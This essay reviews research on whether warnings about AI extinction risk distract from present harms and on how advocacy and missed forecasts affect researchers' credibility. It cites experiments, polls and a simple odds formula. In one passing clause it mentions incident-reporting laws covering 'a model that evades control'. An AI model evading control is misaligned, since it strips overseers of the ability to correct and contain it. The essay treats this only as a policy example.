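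Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to the pause letter the same week. Its first footnote had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, their 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. They wrote that harms such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power came from the decisions of people and companies. In their view, talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from those responsible. They wanted rules requiring companies to document their training data and disclose when content was synthetic.

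In an editorial that June, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature* repeated the objection and asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a House of Lords committee that raised a similar objection. The committee called fears of human extinction exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, but it did not rule out catastrophe.

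*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates some of the causal claims in the objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. One is that this talk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from those harms. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and may also have caused the fears about extinction. Another claim is that the talk gives technology executives a larger role in the debate. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation could distract from current harms, but questions whether warnings about extinction made them prominent.

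### Hoes and Gilardi's test

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether extinction warnings reduce people's concern about present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, about either the existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group saw none.

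Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. All groups remained more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones.

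One result did suggest a distraction effect. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, perhaps because extinction made other harms look small by comparison. After a correction for the large number of tests, the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third experiment did not reproduce it. Ratings there rose by an estimated 0.11 points, and the p-value implies a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one from a few headlines looks unlikely.

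The experiments measured what individuals thought shortly after reading, and the main results use separate ratings for each kind of harm. Someone can rate both extinction and biased hiring software as very serious, but a legislative committee with time for one AI hearing has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Narayanan, Kapoor and *Stochastic Parrots* were largely concerned with these institutional effects, so the experiments do not refute that part of their objection.

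*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined news media in 27 countries and found that coverage focused more on present, tangible risks than on warnings about superintelligence. This is only a partial check, because legislators may behave differently from editors. To find out, researchers could count the hearings, research grants and regulatory staff assigned to each kind of harm before and after the 2023 statements. They would need to account for ChatGPT, which increased interest in both kinds. Some policies also address both, since an incident-reporting law can cover a hacked company as well as a model that evades control.

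### When advocacy costs credibility

The most relevant test of whether scientists lose credibility by speaking out concerns climate change. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six social media posts by a fictional climate scientist. Some posts only described a finding or its risks, while others urged action. The scientist's credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants. It stayed high for the other five posts, including one that called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal-fired plants. Advocacy, even for a specific policy, did not in itself damage his credibility, and the effect depended on which policy he supported.

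By analogy, the extinction statement may be fairly safe for a scientist to sign because it doesn't propose a policy, while a call to ban superintelligence or license developers may put more credibility at risk. But Kotcher and colleagues did not vary how extreme the scientist's prediction was, so their experiment can't confirm or refute the anonymous Democrat's claim to Axios that extreme predictions undermine the credibility of people who make them. A direct test would attribute several warnings, ranging from large job losses to human extinction, to the same AI researcher and ask readers how much they trusted the researcher on other subjects.

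Taking sides in an election appears to damage credibility more. Floyd Zhang (2023) studied *Nature*'s 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden for president in an experiment with 4,260 Americans. Trump supporters, the readers *Nature* most needed to persuade, trusted the journal much less if they learned of the endorsement, and were considerably less likely to request its articles on Covid-19 vaccines. Their trust in scientists in general also fell. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and the study found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's view of either candidate.

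Warning about AI differs from endorsing a candidate, but it could come to seem more partisan if one party adopts the cause. Researchers who publicly support Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, for example, might lose some Republicans' trust on technical questions too. Having signatories from both parties, such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice on the 2025 statement, might reduce this risk, but nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

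Readers may also suspect company heads of self-interest. The conservatives in the Engagious groups may have doubted the executives' motives, disliked them for political reasons or found the danger implausible. Kotcher and colleagues' fictional scientist had no company to promote, so their result gives little reassurance to Amodei or Altman.

### Repeated letters and missed dates

No experiment appears to have tested whether a second or fifth open letter on AI has less effect than the first. The number of Americans who name AI as an extinction risk has grown during more than three years of public warnings, so the public has not obviously stopped listening. But the growth may owe more to AI's rapid progress and the incidents of 2026 than to the letters. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge a repeated claim as more likely to be true, so repeating the warnings could make them more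 persuasive. It could also bore legislators who have already made up their minds.

Warnings that don't come true are a more serious threat to credibility. The best evidence comes from hazards that are far more frequent than AI catastrophes. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas of the United States where false alarms had been more common, presumably because residents had become less willing to take shelter. The comparison with AI is limited, because residents can judge dozens of tornado warnings over the years but nobody can learn from repeated extinctions.

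How much a missed date should count against forecasters depends on how confident they were. Suppose they gave a probability *a* that something would happen by a certain date, and sceptics gave a lower probability *b*. If the date passes and nothing happens, a reader should multiply the odds that the forecasters had the better model by

(1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)

Suppose forecasters gave an event a 90% chance of happening by a certain date, sceptics gave it 2%, and it did not happen. A reader who started out undecided should now give the forecasters only about a 9% chance of having the better model. If the forecasters had said 20%, the reader should still give them about 45%. Stating uncertainty honestly therefore protects a forecaster's reputation if readers remember it, but readers of *AI 2027* may remember only the year in the title.

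Sceptics have got dates wrong too. Kestin and Soares note that AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had once predicted. A reader who trusts *AI 2027* less because its dates were too early should also trust people less if they expected such results to take much longer. It is not known whether politicians do this, but researchers could find out by showing some legislators both sides' past forecasts before a new warning, and showing others only the warning.
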